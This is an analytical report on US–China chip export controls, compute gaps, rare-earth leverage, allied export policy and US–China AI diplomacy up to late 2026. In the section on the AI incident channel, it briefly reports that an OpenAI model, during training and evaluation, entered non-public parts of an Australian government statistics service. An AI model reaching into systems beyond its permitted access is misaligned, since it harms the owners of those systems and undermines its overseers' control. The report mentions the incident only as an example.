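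Renting may provide even more compute. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, cites an October 2026 South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's annual output. This forecast was made before the November restriction on remote access. If the restriction works, it could deprive Chinese companies of more compute than Huawei can add in the same period.

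Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. When a cloud company outside China runs one of these models for its own customers, the chips don't count as China's in any of these ratios. The compute gap is therefore a better guide to who can train the next model than to whose models people use.

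### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). In November 2026 the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

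On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company because of a risk, which is a lower standard than prosecutors have to meet.

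Huang had resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him hours before BIS announced the listing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed the listing for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others.

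If those reports are right, the delay was due more to a lack of political will than of legal power. BIS already had the authority to list Megaspeed, but it had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025. This is a reason to doubt that Washington will sustain the enforcement that Rhodium's 12x figure depends on. But the scandal has made the issue much harder to ignore. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

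### The gap between models

Dan Wang puts the American lead in AI models at six to nine months. Brookings describes it as "several months or more". In late November 2026 Parekh wrote that the lead was growing from between three and six months to nine, as Washington and American laboratories acted simultaneously against smuggling, remote access and distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also wrote that the gap could be nine months. These are informed observers' judgements, and the size of the gap depends on the task. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked near the top of one general performance index but did far worse than the best closed models in simulated cyberattacks.

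A lead of six to nine months is much shorter than the 15.5 to 23.5 months that a sixfold compute gap implies. Distillation and published research explain part of the difference, since both let Chinese laboratories run fewer experiments. Another part arises because the sixfold gap compares whole countries. American compute is divided among several leading laboratories and many other users, and Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If compute grows fourfold a year, that implies a lag of 11 months, which is much closer to the observed lead.

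Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run every experiment at once. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. If that relationship held for other compute advantages, doubling the compute gap would speed up American research relative to Chinese research by only about 40%.

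These figures support Anthropic's premise that a lead in chips becomes a lead in models, but the lead in models is considerably shorter. A 15.5-month lag in compute now corresponds to a lead of six to nine months in models. If that ratio holds, a 12x gap in compute would produce a lead of about 8 to 12.5 months. Anthropic hoped for 12 to 24 months by 2028. On this rough estimate, chip controls alone would barely reach the bottom of that range, and Washington would also have to limit distillation. The estimate could be too low if AI systems take over more of the research, because more compute would then provide more researchers as well as more experiments.

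### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang's camp argues that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won on its own. While Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, developers there had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips while they can get them. When they can't, their work exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Chinese labs also tend to publish their methods, so Huawei can learn what the next models will need. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage but could improve Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest.

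Anthropic and others reply that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China was working on domestic chip production for years before the AI boom. Patel and colleagues compare the effort to Beijing's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which also helped domestic companies. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep demand for Chinese chips high through procurement rules and restrictions on foreign chips, whatever Washington does. Beijing's ban on the H20 is good evidence for this, since it came just after Washington agreed to sales. *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes Huawei's strategy to both American controls and Chinese pressure to buy local products.

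Both sides are partly right, because the controls affect demand and supply differently. Denying China Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while denying it advanced lithography machines and foreign memory limits the number and quality of chips Huawei can make. As long as supply is the bottleneck, extra demand brings Huawei revenue and experience but few additional chips. The Institute for Progress uses the same reasoning to argue that American chips sold to China would add to its compute instead of replacing Huawei's. The argument that the controls accelerate China's chipmaking will become stronger towards 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned, because Huawei could then make more chips to meet demand.

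The controls have also changed what Huawei tries to build. Without access to the best lithography machines, it plans to stack layers of circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the equipment for bonding the layers. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first and does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a more advanced process.

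## Does supplying or withholding chips give power over other countries?

A shortage of chips gives Washington influence over another government only if that government would rather accept American conditions than go without the chips. Beijing has several times made its companies go without them. It has also threatened to withhold rare earths, and Washington suspended an export rule in return for relief from that threat. Governments that depend more heavily on American chips have changed whom they trade with, and some have tightened their own export rules. There is much less evidence that they have changed how they regulate AI.

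### How Beijing steered buyers away from Nvidia

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it would resume selling the H20 in China. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track or control it. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely, according to TRT World. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, Fortune (2025) reported, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

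Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions that some members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. Their bill was meant to help catch smugglers and had not passed, but it still gave Beijing a security argument against chips that Washington was willing to sell.

Chinese officials then discouraged purchases in stages:

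- In August 2025 they urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.
- In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
- In November Reuters reported new guidance that data centres with state funding must use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel their orders for them.

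Remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have contributed to China's guidance against the H20. He said on television in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that the remarks helped prompt the guidance because some Chinese leaders found them insulting. Lutnick was stating the usual case for selling chips to China, but that strategy is hard to pursue in public because the Chinese government also hears it.

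### The H200s in Hong Kong

The H200 is a better test of the strategy because Chinese companies badly wanted it. The figures below come from PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first two rows also cover a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

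| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to Chinese-tied companies | More than 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies had each obtained | About 10,000 |

At $30,000 per chip, a rough but plausible price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved. By November, most of the approved chips had still not reached China, and the lack of an American licence was no longer the reason.

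On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. He was probably right about the cause, but Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. The companies had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. Beijing's restrictions therefore sent some demand to Huawei and some to other Nvidia products.

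The shortage led Beijing to relax its position slightly. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted the companies to use the H200s for training models and Chinese chips for running them. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

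Beijing also tried to get the computing power without opening its home market. According to a Financial Times account summarised in 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, regulators let companies ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong had too few data centres and too little spare electricity to run many of them. Purchases also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency.

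These limits keep China's dependence low. If Beijing admitted 200,000 H200s in a year and Huawei made the equivalent of 390,000 to 880,000 more (the estimates of CNAS and Epoch AI), American chips would make up 19% to 34% of the new supply. If China had taken everything the American rule might allow, the share would have been about two-thirds, using the lower estimate for Huawei. Losing a fifth to a third of new supply would still hurt, but the threat of it would not force a large country to accept foreign rules.

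American licence conditions also apply only to chips that someone buys. If Chinese companies had bought 900,000 H200s, the conditions on model weights and remote users could have covered much of China's cloud industry. With a tenth of that number, the conditions cover little of it. Washington's offer changed some purchases and led Beijing to relax one import restriction slightly, but there is no sign that it changed any Chinese AI rule.

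China's refusals may have influenced US export policy. After China turned down the H20, supporters of chip sales could argue that only a better chip would keep Chinese developers on American technology, and within months President Trump had approved the H200. But Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had also lobbied for months, and the two governments had been negotiating over trade, so it is hard to say how much the refusals mattered.

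### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

China has more power as a supplier of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as magnets, lasers and polishing materials. Chipmaking machines contain many of these products. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

On 9 October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry announced controls modelled on American ones. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a foreign-made product if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of its value:

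Chinese rare-earth share = value of controlled Chinese rare earths ÷ value of the product

A lithography machine selling for $200 million would reach the 0.1% threshold with $200,000 of these materials. American rules on foreign goods with American parts usually start at 10% or 25% of the value, although some chip rules have no minimum.

The ministry would review applications case by case if the materials were for making or developing any of the following:

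- processors at 14 nanometres or below;
- memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- the equipment and materials used to make or test such chips;
- AI with potential military uses.

Beijing now proposed to ask TSMC, Samsung and their suppliers how they would use Chinese metals, much as Washington had asked how Chinese companies would use advanced chips.

Ten days earlier, BIS had issued its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Previously a listed Chinese company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. President Trump answered the rare-earth controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on critical software.

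Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Afterwards China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year. The 0.1% threshold was due to apply from 1 December, so it never took effect. Beijing got the United States to suspend an export rule by threatening to restrict rare earth exports, without blocking any shipments under that threshold.

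It did not get the older chip controls removed. Each government gave up a measure that was only weeks old, and Trump said he had not discussed Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi. Six weeks later he approved H200 sales to China. That may have been a further concession, though Huang's lobbying explains it at least as well.

Fear of Chinese retaliation may also explain why BIS then added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year. If so, China's control of rare earths limited enforcement of the chip rules more than it changed the rules themselves.

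### What China has kept in reserve

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth export controls was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this as part of a wider extension of the trade truce by both governments. The suspended measures also cover industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (Business Standard, 2026).

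Other Chinese controls have stayed in force throughout the truce. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strongest magnets. Beijing can delay these licences at any time, so it has kept its leverage.

Beijing's response to Washington's remote-access rule suggests that rare earths do not give it a veto over American chip policy. Washington issued the rule a week after the November extension. China's Commerce Ministry objected, but on 24 November it also extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in place.

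Beijing may have decided that the remote-access rule was not worth breaking the truce over, or it may have been saving its strongest measures for a later dispute. The short extensions suggest the second explanation, because they let Beijing reconsider every two months. In either case, the rule went ahead in 2026 despite the threat that had stopped the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

A supplier also loses some of its power by using it. Manufacturers that fear losing Chinese rare earths have a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. But new refineries take years to build, so Beijing can probably keep making this threat for the rest of the decade.

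### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia involved chips far simpler than Nvidia's. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes basic components such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in huge numbers. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the listing to Nexperia.

Dutch court documents show that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to qualify for an exemption. On 30 September, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia. It said it acted because serious management failings threatened Europe's supply of chips, and denied acting under American pressure. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive.

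China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Beijing began allowing exports again after the Busan meeting, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

Beijing therefore changed a European government's decision by withholding parts that often cost a few cents each. The Dutch retreat did not restore the old arrangement, because the company's European and Chinese operations kept fighting over control and supplies. But the case shows that a country can have a chokepoint without making the most advanced chips, since a lack of cheap transistors also stops a car factory.

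### The terms on which allies followed Washington

The chip controls on China depend on countries that have chokepoints of their own. These include the Netherlands, where ASML is based; Japan, which has equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon and supplies most of the world's light-sensitive chemicals for lithography; and South Korea, which has memory makers.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to join Washington's export restrictions, but they used their own national laws. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. A year later, the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that Washington had been controlling directly, though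 their sale was still restricted.

The Netherlands and Japan benefited from cooperating with American controls. When BIS extended those controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from both countries because they had comparable rules. But Bloomberg had reported in September that Chinese officials were threatening Japan with severe retaliation if it tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals.

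South Korea was in a weaker position. Washington used the foreign direct product rule to apply its limits on high-bandwidth memory directly to Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies also have large memory factories in China that need a steady supply of American equipment. They had open-ended permission to import it, but BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw that permission, and then replaced it with one-year approvals starting with 2026. The companies can keep their factories running, but Washington can set new terms each year.

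### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would put a deadline on the bargaining with allies. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) explains that the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing would also affect machines already in Chinese factories.

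The Dutch government's immediate aim is to keep the bill out of the annual US defence budget law, which Congress nearly always passes. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany has its own reason to oppose the bill, because two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

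These accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in emphasizing divisions among American allies. But the reports quote ministers by name and rely partly on Politico and Reuters, so the opposition is real.

EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from European controls. That may be true, but the American complaint is mainly about equipment and servicing that European rules still allow. Supporters of the bill can point out that Huawei's 7-nanometre chips came from factories using foreign lithography machines, many of them bought legally.

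*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the MATCH Act and two other chip measures in the defence law. Beijing's public objections have mostly been general warnings about supply chains rather than threats of a particular reprisal. It may not need to be more specific, because everyone involved in the dispute knows that it could restrict rare-earth exports again when the current suspension ends on 10 January.

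The Netherlands and Japan changed their export rules under American pressure in 2023, when Washington negotiated with them and left the licensing to their governments. By early December 2026, the bill to compel them had led to a European coalition against it and no new restrictions. Congress could still pass the bill, and Washington could enforce it because ASML's machines contain American parts. Washington would then rely less on its allies' consent, and could expect less help from them where American law doesn't reach.

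### Security conditions in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is probably the clearest case of a country changing its suppliers to get American chips. G42, its leading AI company, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware, saying, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 then sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security terms that the US and UAE governments had helped negotiate.

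A larger agreement followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home with American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

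In exchange for American chips, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia changed suppliers and promised to change some security rules. These rules cover who may enter the data centres, who may rent the chips and where the chips may be sent. The published terms do not require the two countries to test AI models for dangerous capabilities or to limit what their own developers train.

The Gulf states had some leverage too. They offered capital, cheap energy and quick construction, and the 2025 agreement let them host far more computing power than the Biden administration's caps would have. The Emirates may well have thought they lost little by giving up Huawei, especially since Huawei had few AI chips to export.

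### Malaysia, Singapore and the November licences

Malaysia had responded to American pressure before the November 2026 rule required licences for AI chips going there. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, after the White House adviser David Sacks drew attention to it. In July 2025, as Washington considered restricting chip sales to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring companies to get a permit to export or re-export American AI chips and to give at least 30 days' notice.

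That permit is the best example in Southeast Asia of chip supply changing a local law. But the rule covers chips, and it helps enforce an American policy more than it regulates AI in Malaysia.

The Malaysian and Singaporean governments also complied in November 2026. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should follow the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. It belongs to WAICO but did not resist an American rule aimed at Chinese companies.

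Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that the government also called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get round other countries' laws.

Banks and investors may enforce the rule more quickly than governments. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that lenders and investors were reassessing Malaysian projects that depended on Chinese demand. If a data centre has to show who its tenants are before it can borrow, it will probably screen them, even if no Malaysian official asks it to.

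Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) saw this as a chance for Southeast Asian governments to tighten their oversight of data centres. But as of late November these were only suggestions, and the immediate effect was on contracts and loans.

The region's governments would still like to serve both sides. American and Chinese technology companies have both pledged billions of dollars there (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). Those governments could resist Washington more easily if Huawei had chips to spare.

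### Sovereignty as a reply to dependence

Losing access to an American model can be more abrupt than losing access to chips. A country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, perhaps for years. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, foreign users lost them the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that the producing country can withdraw access "without regard to alliances", and that dependence on foreign models is becoming a national security risk as they become more useful for defending computer networks.

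Woodward and Rogoyski think it is only partly feasible for nearly all countries to respond by building their own AI. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so matching the leaders in three years would cost 8 to 43 times as much as it does now. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

Catching up with today's models is much easier than keeping up with the leaders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is based on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, three years from now a country could train the equivalent of today's best model with one twenty-seventh of the compute. That model could be good enough for a tax office or a hospital, but it might not be for a cyber defence team facing attackers who use the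 latest models.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a combination of measures:

- negotiating guarantees of access with the producing countries;
- running models in domestic data centres, under domestic control;
- keeping open-weight models as a fallback;
- pooling resources with neighbouring countries;
- training and keeping skilled people;
- improving basic cyber security, since ordinary failings still account for most successful intrusions.

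Most of these would make a country less dependent on American models, but running models domestically requires chips, and for most countries the best available chips are still American. A government frightened by the June episode might therefore buy more from Nvidia while using fewer American models. Washington would then have less influence over the models running in that country's data centres, though it would keep some over the data centres themselves.

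Falling back on open-weight models has a similar problem. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, so relying on future versions would mean depending on Beijing to keep allowing their release. But a government can keep running a model it has already downloaded, whatever Beijing or Washington decides. This protects against a sudden cut-off better than any promise of access, although the model will gradually fall behind newer ones.

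Woodward and Rogoyski make an argument about what governments should do, but they don't show that any country changed suppliers because of the June order. Access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, so users had little time to replace it. A second or longer withdrawal would be a much stronger reason to pay for alternatives.

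## Can Washington and Beijing agree on AI rules while they fight over chips?

The threat of losing American chips has changed many countries' trade rules but few of their AI rules. Washington and Beijing have negotiated over AI rules and reached several modest understandings between May 2024 and November 2026, some within days or weeks of a new dispute over chips. But none limits how much compute either country may use, so they are weak evidence that AI rules can be kept separate from chips.

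| Meeting | Result on AI | What was happening on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Exchange of views | Washington had revoked some licences to supply Huawei a week earlier |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons | BIS tightened its controls 16 days later |
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | No agreement | Both sides suspended new export rules |
| Beijing, 14 May 2026 | No formal dialogue until September | BIS had approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers |
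| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The first licensed H200s had arrived a month earlier |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | The remote-access rule took effect the same day |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and later Anthropic's head of national security, co-led the American delegation. The two sides discussed the risks of AI but issued no joint statement.

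In separate accounts of the meeting, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. China therefore brought the chip controls into the first meeting on AI safety, although American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

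In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' official accounts record this, so there is little doubt about what the leaders agreed. Xi also criticised "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies, but he did not make the nuclear statement conditional on changing those controls. Neither government withdrew the statement after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory that December and China banned mineral exports to the United States in response.

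The commitment was easy for Washington to make because the United States, Britain and France had already declared in 2022 that humans would control their nuclear weapons. China agreed to the commitment in Lima, but the agreement included no way to check compliance.

### Busan and Beijing

In Busan, Trump agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Xi suspending China's new rare-earth controls. The American suspension ran until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The deal did not cover AI safety. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI as one of several possible areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease.

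Trade also dominated the Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commitments on soybeans, energy and aircraft. The leaders also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Their governments set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

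US and Chinese officials discussed AI again on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

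Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but by 2026 the negotiators who discussed AI also handled tariffs and the trade truce. China's Commerce Ministry, which speaks for Beijing on these talks, also licenses rare-earth exports and later protested against the remote-access rule. The officials who could trade AI commitments for chips were already negotiating with each other, though this doesn't prove that anyone made such a trade.

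At the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both in the seventh of its eight points. The fifth point extends the results of the October 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, which included the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, an American export rule. The Chinese list does not mention chips or make either point depend on the other.

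The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing's list still calls it the "AI Dialogue". *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that all US government documents would adopt "super intelligence".

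The difference could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement. The US government now refers to AI in general by a term that researchers usually reserve for systems far beyond human ability. A rule about "SI models" could be read as covering every chatbot or only systems that nobody has built yet.

The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Beijing's list includes an exchange of views on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The word "benefits" may matter to Beijing because it gives Chinese negotiators an opening to raise access to technology. Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group. He expected the governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*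 (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics.

Neither government promised to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That seems too dismissive, since the two rival governments had agreed to warn each other about dangerous failures, although they had not yet settled most details of how the warnings would work.

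EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. They had also not announced a separate date for the dialogue's next exchange, due that month. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

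OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have seen an American system inside a government network and had to decide whether the intrusion was deliberate. A prompt explanation from Washington could have prevented a dangerous reaction, but only if Washington had known about the incident and Beijing had believed the explanation.

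### The Shenzhen understandings

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials had told CNBC that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

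Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow such regulation.

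Bessent described a more specific understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These are different commitments. If a commander orders an attack and sends drones that choose their own targets, the third version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first would require a human to help choose each target. Under the second, the answer depends on whether a single strike counts as a major action. Armies are much more likely to disagree about such cases than about a computer starting a war by itself.

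The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less precise. Both governments included the Lima wording in their written accounts, while Bessent was speaking on television about a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

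Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) leads with the overall relationship. It reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and that Xi called for more communication on trade and for each country to address the other's concerns. Xi could have meant the chip controls when he mentioned concerns, but such language is common in Chinese diplomacy.

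### The case for keeping chips and rules separate

Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, saying "there's nothing to do with competition" in an agreement to keep a human involved in major operations.

This argument about shared dangers is reasonable, because a war started by a faulty AI system would hurt both countries, whichever had more chips.

The timing also supports Bessent. The September agreement followed the first H200 deliveries to China, as the chip trade was opening slightly. The Shenzhen understandings came in the same week that a new US rule closed off much of China's access to rented chips. If chip relations largely determined what the two governments could agree on AI, Shenzhen should have produced less than the September agreement. Its result on guardrails was vaguer, but it also produced a new one on military AI. Despite the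 rule, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

However, six meetings are a small and biased sample, because leaders tend to sign statements on matters where they already expect to agree. If chip disputes stop negotiators from proposing a more ambitious deal, summit statements will not show it.

In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later Xi accepted the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Beijing can evidently link issues or separate them as it chooses. Its restraint over the remote-access rule may have had more to do with preserving the trade truce than with any principle about AI.

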